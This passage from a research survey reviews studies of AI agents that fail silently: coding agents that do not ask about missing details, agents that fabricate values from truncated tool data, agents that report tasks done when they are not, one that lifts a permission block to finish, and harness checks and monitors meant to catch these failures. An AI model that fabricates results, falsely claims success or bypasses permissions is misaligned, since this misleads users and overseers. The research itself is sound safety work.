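where q sets the width of the range, γ is a step size, α is the acceptable miss rate, and "miss" is 1 if the expert's movement fell outside the range and 0 if it didn't. With α at 10%, each miss widens the range nine times as much as each hit narrows it, so q settles only when about one movement in ten is a miss. The robot asked for more help after the expert's switch and learned the zigzag faster than with an earlier method. The miss rate approaches its target over a long run whatever the data look like, but the robot may miss often just after a shift, and the method depends on a person continuing to give feedback.

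A third group recalibrates with new tasks. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. At each step, the model receives similar expert demonstrations. A small added network predicts how far the model's next movement will be from the expert's, and the robot asks for help when this predicted gap exceeds a threshold.

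To choose the threshold, Liu and colleagues ran whole tasks at each candidate value and counted the failures. With a 20% limit and 200 tasks, for example, a system right at the limit would average 40 failures. A threshold passes only if its failures are so far below that average that luck is an unlikely explanation. Of the thresholds that pass, the method picks the one with the fewest requests for help. It then adds the expert's corrections to the stored demonstrations, which changes the robot's behaviour, so it repeats the calibration on new tasks.

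The system met its target in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task set, all in simulation. The targets were modest, at 65% to 80% for three of the task sets and 35% to 40% for the one with long tasks. With the best of the three models, the success rate averaged 62.8% without help and 72.0% with it, but the robot asked for help at 49% of its decision points. Asking equally often at random moments gave 65.5%, so most of the gain came from asking at the right time. In CoinRun, by contrast, random calls for help beat calls based on the agent's uncertainty. The expert was another program, so the frequent requests, which would exhaust a person, were not a problem.

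All three approaches need information about the new conditions, whether a measurement, a person's feedback or a batch of new tasks. Until they have it, the robot may fail silently under the old threshold.

### Coding agents with missing details

Users often leave out something a coding agent needs, such as the error message they saw or the behaviour they expected. Such requests are OOD relative to many coding tests, which use complete descriptions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 issues (bug reports and similar requests) from SWE-bench Verified, a coding test whose creators had removed issues without enough detail. A language model rewrote each issue as a short summary that left out much of the detail. A second model, which had the full issue, played the user and answered the agent's questions using only that issue.

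In the first experiment, the agents saw either the full issue, the summary alone, or the summary with an instruction to ask questions. Asking questions helped every model. With the summary and questions, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many issues as it did with the full text. The figure was 54% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which asked vaguer questions. The models almost never asked questions unless instructed to.

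The second experiment tested whether agents could tell which issues needed clarification. Each agent received either a full issue or a summary, with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt allowed the agent to ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest described asking as critical to success. The table shows how often each model failed to ask about a summary (missed) and how often it asked about a full issue (needless).

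| Model | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Under the strong prompt, Llama asked questions on about 94% of the summaries and 93% of the full issues. The prompt made it ask more but did not make it better at recognizing when information was missing. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. The summaries should have been easy to spot, since they had fewer code snippets and error messages than the vague issues that real users write. The experiment counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, but models that had not asked by then rarely asked later.

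The quality of an agent's questions depended partly on what it did before asking. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, yet they obtained almost the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 often asked for implementation details that a user was unlikely to know.

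These models are now old, but some newer ones also often fail to ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete office tasks and a tool for questioning the user, with 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2's first question came 43% of the way through the work and Claude's came 50% of the way through. By then an agent may have based much of its work on a wrong assumption.

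In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied larger projects, where a wrong guess at the start can spread into the design, the code and the tests. They reduced the requirements of 341 games, small apps and websites to vague requests. Six models then questioned simulated users and wrote requirements documents. Asking questions consistently improved the documents and also helped the code that followed, but the models that were best at drawing out information did not always write the best documents. Conversations with expert users were short and efficient, while those with vague users were longer and yielded little. Some users changed their requirements partway through, so a single round of questions at the start would have missed the changes.

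### How often Claude Code asks in practice

Field data from Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, look better than the results of most of these experiments. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed 500,000 interactive sessions and found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as users interrupted, according to a summary of Anthropic's findings reposted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment staff. New users interrupted about 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) and experienced users about 9%.

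Claude Code may ask more questions than the agents in Ambig-SWE because Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. Its planning mode may also prompt questions, and a person is usually present in these sessions.

The reasons for stopping make the comparison less favorable to Claude. Claude, which also classified the reasons, attributed only 13% of its own stops to vague or incomplete requests. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Others were to gather test results (21%), to request missing passwords or access (12%) and to get approval before acting (11%). Among the users' interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in some of those cases the agent had probably gone ahead when it should have asked.

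Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The comparison of questions with interruptions also leaves out every session in which the agent made a wrong assumption without asking and the user didn't notice. A high ratio of questions to interruptions could mean that the agent asks at the right times, or that users are missing its mistakes.

### Needless questions and wrong assumptions

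The confidence threshold for acting alone depends on how much worse a mistake is than a question. For coding, the Ambig-SWE error rates allow a rough calculation. Suppose that 30 of every 100 requests lack a needed detail, that answering a question takes the user 2 minutes, and that each missed question leads to 40 minutes of rework. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.5 would miss 81% of the incomplete requests, and the user would spend about 980 minutes on answers and rework. A moderately worded prompt to check that it had all the necessary information cut the missed share to 9% but raised the share of complete requests that led to needless questions to 24%. The total would then be about 200 minutes, including 34 for needless questions. On these assumptions, the moderate prompt saves time when more than about 2% of requests are incomplete.

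The result depends on someone being there to answer. If an agent working overnight stops at midnight to ask a needless question, it loses the night's work. It could reduce this loss by asking before the user leaves, or by continuing with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. Each question is also a greater burden when one person helps many agents, as Waymo found when its robotaxis overloaded their human helpers.

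People may also stop reading questions carefully if most are pointless, so tests of how well agents ask for help should count needless questions. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing questions about code, was tested on 419 incomplete tasks and 80 complete ones, with at most five questions per task. Every question about a complete task lowers the method's precision, which is the share of its questions that ask for something the task lacks. Some missing details matter more than others, so *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much each type of missing information affects success and uses the results to train agents to ask about the types that matter.

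### Agents that see nothing to ask about

All of these methods depend on some sign of doubt. KnowNo's language model, for example, receives only a text description of the scene. If the vision software misses the metal bowl, the description mentions only one bowl, the request seems clear, and nothing prompts the robot to ask for help. Calibration would account for such errors only if they occurred at a similar rate in the calibration tasks.

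Missing rules cause the same problem for software agents. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 computer tasks so that the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses (the code that runs a model's tool calls), for a total of 20,160 runs. Unclear goals lowered the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered it by only 2.1 points, but they lowered the share of runs that obeyed the constraints by 73.0 points. For instance, an agent might set the right file permissions but open a forbidden credentials file along the way, and a user who checked only the result would think it had succeeded.

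Nobody gave the agent the rule it broke, but users do leave out rules, and the agent could have asked before opening the credentials. Huang and colleagues estimated how much the agents' questions could have helped. For every run in which an agent asked something, they replaced the result with that agent's average on the fully specified task. This would have fixed much of the unfinished work but left most of the broken constraints, so most violations must have come from runs in which the agent asked nothing. An agent notices a missing goal because it can't continue without one, but it can finish a task without noticing that a rule is missing. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so a deployer who tests a model in one harness can't assume that it will ask as often in another.

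Deployers can state the constraints in full, as Huang and colleagues recommend. They can also require a person's approval for certain actions, however confident the agent is. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, but many users turn this off. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, which suggests they were still watching, but they could interrupt only when they noticed something wrong.

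## Agents given wrong or incomplete data by their tools

An agent that looks up a bank balance or counts a shop's orders relies on tools to fetch the data. The tool is often an API, an interface through which one program requests data from another. When a tool fails with an error message, the agent has a clear reason to stop or try something else. If the tool returns wrong data without an error, the agent may pass that data on to its user.

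Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that most tests of agents assume tools return correct results. A faulty result is therefore usually OOD relative to an agent's tests. It is hard to say whether it is also OOD relative to the model's training data, which probably includes many broken files and failed queries. Researchers study how agents handle faulty results through fault injection, deliberately breaking a tool or its output during a test. Two fault-injection studies from November 2026 measured how often agents fail silently on faulty results and what makes silent failure less frequent.

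### Thirty tasks and nine faults

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduces RetryRealistic, a test environment with real files, databases and a local web server. It has 30 tasks, and the minimum number of tool calls needed ranges from two to seven depending on the task. Every task has a known answer and a second way to reach it if the main one fails.

In each faulted run, the software breaks one chosen tool call with one of nine faults. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases clear up half the time if the agent retries. The other six faults persist: denied permission, a missing login, data that can't be found, garbled output, a program that exits with an error, and truncated data. With truncated data, the tool reports success but returns only some of the rows, or altered numbers for some web requests.

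Kaynar and colleagues tested four models: Meta's Llama 3.1 in its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions, DeepSeek-V4, and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each completed 525 faulted runs, for a total of 2,100. A fifth model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared every final answer with the known one. It classed an answer as a fabrication if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value as fact, and a run as an honest failure if the agent reported that it couldn't get the data or gave no result. Two other models graded the same sample of runs and agreed with each other on 94% of them.

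| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one example, an agent had to add up revenue, but a truncated read returned only half the rows. The agent reported $32,000 as the total across all rows, when the right total was $48,750. A reader could not tell from the answer that half the data was missing.

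DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got similar numbers of tasks right, but Claude Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. A deployer comparing only success rates would miss most of the difference between them.

The results also varied by fault:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
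| Denied permission | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Missing login | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Data not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Locked database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Denied permission lowered the success rate the most, but agents usually admitted that they had failed. Truncated data led to fabrication more than twice as often as any other fault, and it had the highest fabrication rate for all four models. Its 38.3% fabrication rate is probably an underestimate, because in 84 of the 307 runs where the truncation fault was triggered, it changed nothing, for example when the result already had only one row.

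Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their data support this, but fault type explains only 6.1% of the variance in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the model only 3.8%. Some of the rest is chance, since a run with a known 38% risk of fabrication could still end either way. The task surely matters too. A deployer could use these results to decide which faults to worry about, but not to predict which runs will end in fabrication.

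### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues found that when agents fabricate, they usually do so early, rather than after retrying a broken tool many times and running low on steps. In what they call "silent ingestion", the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first arrives, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on it. In 91% of the runs where truncated or garbled data was triggered, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

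Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried once or not at all. This difference doesn't show that retrying makes agents more honest, because calls that return truncated data never fail visibly, so all of those runs fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. When a tool denied access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

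A separate experiment gives better evidence because it varied only what the tool returned. In 27 of the tasks, the same call returned truncated data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable.

| Returned content | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Message of unavailability | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

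The share of honest failures hardly changed. The clear message mainly replaced fabrications with correct answers, presumably because agents then looked for the second route. The effect varied a lot between models. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% with truncated data to 0% with the message, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper contrast in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that is now old. They made the model call a tool that always returned something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value the data couldn't support, or declined for an invented reason. When the tool reported an error, the model gave no dishonest answers at all. When the tool reported success but had replaced the value with a "redacted" placeholder, 45.3% of answers were dishonest.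 (This measure includes answers that repeat an unusable value as if it were real, which a user would probably notice.)

Truncation caused little trouble in that study, with a rate of 3.5%. Sethi and colleagues cut the response off before the requested value, whereas the truncated data in RetryRealistic still contained plausible numbers to add up.

Other benchmarks show the same general pattern. In ToolMaze, from *When Tools Fail* (2026), recovery rates were 37.15% lower when tools returned corrupted results than when they reported explicit errors.

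### Reasoning, honesty prompts and a monitor

Kaynar and colleagues repeated their main experiment with several changes to the agents.

| Condition | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated with truncated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged agents | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38% |
| No written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Honesty prompt | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor, code checks only | 54.7% | 13.4% | 41% |
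| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32% |

The agents normally wrote out some reasoning before each action. Without this step, they got just as many tasks right but fabricated more, with every model and every fault. Presumably, an agent is less likely to use a result after writing that it looks incomplete. In AbstentionBench, by contrast, models trained to reason at length abstained less. The two findings are compatible because AbstentionBench compared differently trained models, whereas this experiment changed only whether the same model wrote out its reasoning.

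The honesty prompt instructed agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value. It cut fabrication after denied permission from 15% to 6% but had no effect when data was truncated. An agent can follow the instruction only if it notices that data is missing.

A more specific instruction worked better for Sethi and colleagues. Before each answer, the model had to write whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and the instruction listed the kinds of result that count as failed. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. But every tool result in their test was unusable, so the experiment didn't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. The instruction also probably wouldn't have caught the revenue error, because half a table of valid rows looks like a successful retrieval.

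The monitor combined a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. Once an error had appeared, the model reviewed each later step and could send the agent advice. Before the final answer was sent, the code checked whether the answer's main values appeared in any tool result, and recalculated sums, averages and counts from the rows the agent had received. If a check failed, the agent could revise its answer once. In an earlier version, a model alone judged whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones.

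The full monitor raised the success rate and lowered the fabrication rate, but added about six model calls per run. Sonnet 4.6 is stronger than any of the four agents, so part of the gain may come from its advice rather than from the checks. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate also fell by 5.7 points, while its fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points.

The monitor helped least with truncated data. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with that fault because no error appeared to trigger it. The code checks didn't help either. An answer of $32,000 passes them because it is the correct sum of the rows that arrived.

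In a further experiment, Kaynar and colleagues let agents repair the fault themselves by removing an earlier block on changing file permissions. DeepSeek-V4's success rate after being denied permission rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. Outside a test, someone may have denied the permission on purpose, and a deployer might well prefer that the agent report that it failed.

These rates apply only to runs in which the researchers planned a fault. The study does not measure how often tools truncate data in ordinary use. It also covers only a limited set of tools and four models, none of them among the strongest of late 2026.

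### Real APIs that ignore part of a request

Silent faults are easy to find in real services. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research APIs. Eleven failed silently in at least one way:

- Ten ignored a filter with a plausible but wrong name and returned the count for all records.
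- Six of the 14 they could test returned fewer records than the request asked for, without an error.
- Three ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, such as a bad date.

The largest error came from ChEMBL, a chemistry database, which returned a count of 2,921,148 when the right count was 4,225. A careful reader might question a number 691 times too large, but hardly anyone would question the count from iNaturalist, a wildlife database, which was 18,185 instead of 11,212. These probes show that a plausible mistake can produce a silent failure, but they don't measure how often agents make such mistakes.

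Commercial services behave similarly. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a people-search service that found 28,417 vice presidents at companies of a certain size when the request used the vendor's code, "vp", but none when it used "vice_president". When the request gave the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the size and returned 160,884 people. None of these requests produced an error.

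Across 27 vendors, Li and colleagues found that the way the documentation specified accepted values predicted which mistakes would fail silently. When it gave the values in a form that software can check, all 111 flawed requests led to an error. When it described them only in prose, 44 of 61 failed silently. Nearly all the errors came from an intermediary service that checks each request against the published machine-readable rules before passing it on. The researchers are affiliated with the company that runs this service.

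Li and colleagues also ran 12 models as agents on such services. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent tried a different value in only 11 and never found one that worked. In 41% of the 94 runs, the agent told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. For one field, all 88 attempts failed because the documentation gave only an example of an accepted value. After the researchers listed the accepted values in a checkable form, none of 89 attempts failed.

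### Checking a count with extra queries

Many APIs have no such list, or accept a valid request but misinterpret it. In either case, a wrong count looks the same as a correct one. SilentGuard, a system by Dip and colleagues, checks a count by sending the API more queries. It runs in the harness and needs no extra language model calls.

Its main test for counts is an identity. The records that meet a condition and the records that don't must add up to all the records. If N is the count that the API returns, then for two conditions A and B

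N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose an agent asks a catalogue's API how many tissue samples passed quality control and came from tumours. To check the answer, the harness also asks how many passed and did not come from tumours, then compares the sum with the total that passed. If 250 samples passed, 90 of them from tumours, a working API returns 90 and 160, which add up to 250. An API that ignores the tumour condition returns 250 for both queries, and the sum of 500 proves that something is wrong. The harness repeats the test for each condition in the request, because the API might ignore any of them.

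The identity check can't detect an error that is consistent across queries. If the API wrongly counts 20 "tumour-adjacent" samples as tumours, it returns counts of 110 and 140, which still add up to the total of 250. Dip and colleagues also deliberately built an API that gives consistent wrong answers, and the check caught only 2.8% of them.

When a count fails the check, the harness sends the same call once more. If the second count also fails, the harness removes the number from the result before the agent sees it. From then on, the harness accepts only a count that has passed the check, or the answer that the count can't be determined. SilentGuard also has checks learned from examples of normal responses. Those can raise false alarms, so when one fails, the harness only warns the agent.

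### Evidence, permission and enforcement

To test SilentGuard, Dip and colleagues created AgentOrchBench. In each of its 36 main tasks, an agent must find how many of 400 invented records in a catalogue meet two or three conditions. The catalogue returns only a count, so the agent can't inspect the records. The researchers injected six types of silent fault, which persist when the agent repeats a call. They tested seven open models: Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Google's Gemma 3 27B, Microsoft's Phi-4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

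The experiments separate three things that might prevent a wrong answer. Evidence is the result of the extra queries. Permission is a prompt that allows the agent to say the count can't be determined. Enforcement means that the harness, not the model, controls whether a suspect count can be used. The table shows average results on faulted runs.

| What the agent or harness had | Wrong | Correct | No count given |
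|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% |
| Permission without evidence | 73.3% | 16.4% | 10.3% |
| Enforcement without evidence | 70.8% | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Evidence, as a warning | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Evidence and permission | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| SilentGuard, with values withheld | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% |

In enforcement without evidence, a language model judged each result from the request and response alone, and the harness withheld any result the model judged unreliable. This helped little, but wrong answers fell to 6.1% when the same model also saw the extra queries.

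Showing the judge the extra queries also did little in another version, where the judge could only advise the agent. The judge flagged a result in 82.4% of the faulted runs, but the agent still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of those. Agents apparently treat a number as the expected kind of answer, perhaps because training rewards guessing.

Permission combined with evidence made a large difference on average, but the rate of wrong answers still ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. A deployer who relies on a warning and a prompt therefore has to retest that combination whenever the model changes. With SilentGuard, which withholds the value, none of the seven models exceeded 4%.

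Hiding the failed count from the agent also matters. In one variant, the harness accepted only counts that had passed the check but left the failed count visible. Wrong answers rose to 8.8% on average and 24.8% for the worst model. In about half of the wrong answers, the agent had kept sending different queries until one passed, then reported that query's count even though the query answered a different question.

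### Results for GPT-5.6

Dip and colleagues found the same mistake in three stronger models, the GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced in July. Sol was OpenAI's flagship model at the time, Terra is a cheaper version, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. The table shows how often each gave a wrong count on faulted runs.

| Model | No guard | Warning | Warning and permission | SilentGuard |
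|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Without a guard, Sol had the highest rate of wrong answers of all ten models. It was right on 98.6% of fault-free tasks, so it was good at sending the query and reporting the result, but this produces a wrong answer when the result is false. Sol's greater ability helped it act on a warning, which it did much better than Terra and Luna, but did not help it notice a fault without one.

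When Dip and colleagues told the three models to run the count check themselves, only 4.5% of answers on faulted runs were wrong. But the models' accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, probably because they mostly declined to answer. Accuracy on fault-free tasks was 98.1% with SilentGuard and 71.8% with warnings from the harness, and it isn't clear why the warnings lowered it. These runs took place on an internal platform of Genentech, the biotechnology company where the researchers work, and its policy doesn't allow them to release the logs.

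### What withholding costs

SilentGuard mostly avoids wrong answers by giving no answer. On faulted runs, the open models' share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost correct answers probably came from one fault type, in which the API ignores the word "not". Under this fault, the agent's original count is usually right, but the harness's own check query fails, so the harness withholds the count.

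For every 100 faulted runs, SilentGuard prevents 72 wrong answers but also loses 14 correct ones. This is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a fifth of the benefit from a correct one.

Most tool calls work in practice, so SilentGuard's effect also depends on how common faults are. Dip and colleagues calculated results for a mix in which a quarter of tasks encounter a fault. Without a guard, the agents answered 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers were wrong. With SilentGuard, they answered 67%, and 3.3% of those answers were wrong. Per 1,000 tasks, that is about 680 correct and 220 wrong answers without the guard, and about 650 correct and 20 wrong answers with it, so most of the answers lost were wrong. SilentGuard also roughly doubled the time per faulted run, from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds.

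The trade-off is less favourable for faults that the system wasn't designed for. After finalising the method, the researchers wrote six new fault types and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%. All the remaining wrong answers came from cases where the count check found no problem.

SilentGuard's results were worse for lists than for counts. In tasks that asked for the matching records themselves, again with faults written later, it reduced wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5% of runs but also reduced correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%. It lost about 50 correct lists per 100 runs to avoid 26 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong list does about twice as much harm as a correct one does good.

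The researchers also tried a version that recalculated suspect counts another way instead of withholding them, and released them if they passed a check. It did well on the original faults, with 57.3% correct and 3.0% wrong. But on the new faults, 102 of its 216 answers were wrong, and it had marked 49 of those as verified, which gives users even less reason to doubt them.

Repeating each tool call works when a fault is brief. On ToolMaze faults that affected only the first call, agents that sent every call twice succeeded in 60.4% of runs, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. Repeating calls made no difference on AgentOrchBench, where faults persist. It can also do harm, since on ToolMaze it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average.

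### When a loud error leads to a right answer

An agent can sometimes still complete its task after a guard withholds a value. Dip and colleagues gave agents access to nine real APIs, along with documentation in which one filter name was wrong. Without a guard, 89.8% of the open models' answers were wrong and 3.5% were correct. With SilentGuard, 21.3% were wrong and 69.5% were correct. For the three GPT-5.6 models, the share of wrong answers fell from 57.8% to 8.9%.

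Most of this effect came from another SilentGuard check, which compares each request with the API's published list of parameters and rejects any name that isn't on it. That check alone, without the count identity, left 21.0% of answers wrong. The rejection is an explicit error that lists the allowed names, so the agent can usually correct its request. In RetryRealistic, too, a clear message that data was unavailable led to more correct answers than truncated data did. Making a tool's failures loud can therefore raise the success rate as well as reduce silent failures.

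Checking filter names doesn't catch badly formatted values. When the documentation gave the right name for iNaturalist's date filter but the wrong date format, the name check passed every request and every answer was wrong. Another SilentGuard test changes a filter's value and checks whether the count changes. It reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but correct answers made up only 2.9% because the agents had no way to learn the right format.

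Whether these methods apply depends on the tool. Dip and colleagues looked at 84 operations in 13 well-documented APIs and judged that 61 allow some exact check. None of the five operations that write data are among the 61. The count identity holds only if every record has a value for the field in question and totals don't change between queries. Either condition can fail in a live database.

### Faulty data that looks normal

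In both studies, the most damaging tool results looked ordinary. A revenue table with half its rows missing looks like a complete but shorter table, and a count of 250 is as plausible as a count of 90. A novelty detector, which flags inputs unlike those seen before, would find little in such results to flag.

Dip and colleagues tested Outcome Monitors, an earlier method by other researchers. It learns what normal responses look like, including the types of values and the relations between fields, and flags responses that break the pattern. On AgentOrchBench, it flagged a smaller share of faulted runs (3.5%) than of fault-free runs (6.2%).

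Yang and colleagues showed that agents are better at rejecting faulty data when it looks out of place. They gave 14 models 418 factual questions and a web search tool, then replaced the right answer in the search results. For a question about the German chancellor, the replacement could be the former chancellor Olaf Scholz, an invented person called Teslan Fengrave, or the number 11. On average, agents repeated plausible replacements 68.0% of the time, invented or implausible ones 36.9% of the time, and unrelated ones 12.6% of the time. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated plausible replacements about half the time.

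Agents can't avoid this by trusting their memory over their tools. An agent searches for the current chancellor mainly because the answer may have changed since its model was trained. Still, the four stronger models also repeated a plausible replacement on 33% to 40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

As in concept shift, each input looks normal by itself. The problem lies in how the tool result relates to the request. To find it, the harness needs information from outside the result, such as a second query, the API's list of parameters or the expected number of rows. In the revenue example, a count of the table's rows would probably have shown that half of them were missing.

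## Agents that report success when the task has failed

An agent can also fail silently when all its tools work. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline's agent that tells a customer it has updated a reservation and refunded $686, although the database has no record of either. This is a false success, a claim that a task is done when the system's state shows it is not.

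Advani looked for false successes in two benchmarks that check the state of the system after each run. Advani does not report results separately for familiar and OOD inputs, so the results describe failures in general.

### How the benchmarks establish the outcome

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), usually written tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A language model plays the customer. The agent has a policy to follow and tools that read and change a database. After the conversation, ordinary code compares the database with the state that a correct run would have left. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer a certain fact, such as a price.

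In the phone company's tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, including one that turns off airplane mode, so the agent must talk the customer through part of the repair. The code then checks conditions such as whether the phone has service.

Advani took 9,876 runs by eight models from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and all of them now have successors. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, which Advani sorted by checking the agent's last message against two lists of text patterns. The first list has phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "all set". The second has phrases that admit a problem or hand over, such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "shall I proceed". Advani counted a failed run as a false success if the message matched only the first list, as an honest failure if it matched only the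 second, and as ambiguous if it matched both or neither.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 44% | 20% |

The last three columns are shares of failures. False successes made up about 10% of all runs in the airline and retail tasks and 0.4% in telecom. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, between 11% and 12% of the success claims in airline and retail were false.

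The telecom figure may be low because the customer can see whether the repair worked. Someone whose phone still has no signal will say so, which makes it hard for the agent to claim success. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. The text patterns could also explain part of the low figure, because they suit refunds and bookings better than repairs and could miss a message like "your data is working again". Still, if every ambiguous telecom failure were a false success, the share would rise only to 21%.

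The second benchmark, AppWorld, imitates nine everyday apps, including Amazon, Gmail and Spotify. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) later added a simulated user. According to *ProST* (2025), AppWorld checks the final database against several hand-written conditions, and 417 of its 750 tasks are OOD relative to its training tasks because they involve unfamiliar apps. An AppWorld agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording to know whether it claimed success.

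Advani used published runs by four models that are now very old: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder. The runs covered four ways of building an agent around the model. Advani excluded two in which the agent always wrote "success" when it finished, whatever had happened, as well as runs that stopped without writing anything. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the remaining 1,879 failed runs.

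The false-success share depends heavily on which runs are excluded. It falls to about 49% if the two remaining designs' 1,042 runs with no status all count as failures. About 71% of these designs' 2,014 claims of success were false, which is the more useful figure for someone reading the agents' reports. The two excluded designs' reports were even less useful, because they always read "success" and so gave no information about the outcome.

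### How reliable the labels are

The text patterns used for tau2-bench are crude. If a customer asks for an exchange and a change of address, and the agent completes only the exchange, the true statement "Your exchange has been processed" counts as a false success because the whole task failed. If the agent apologizes before making a false claim, the run counts as ambiguous instead.

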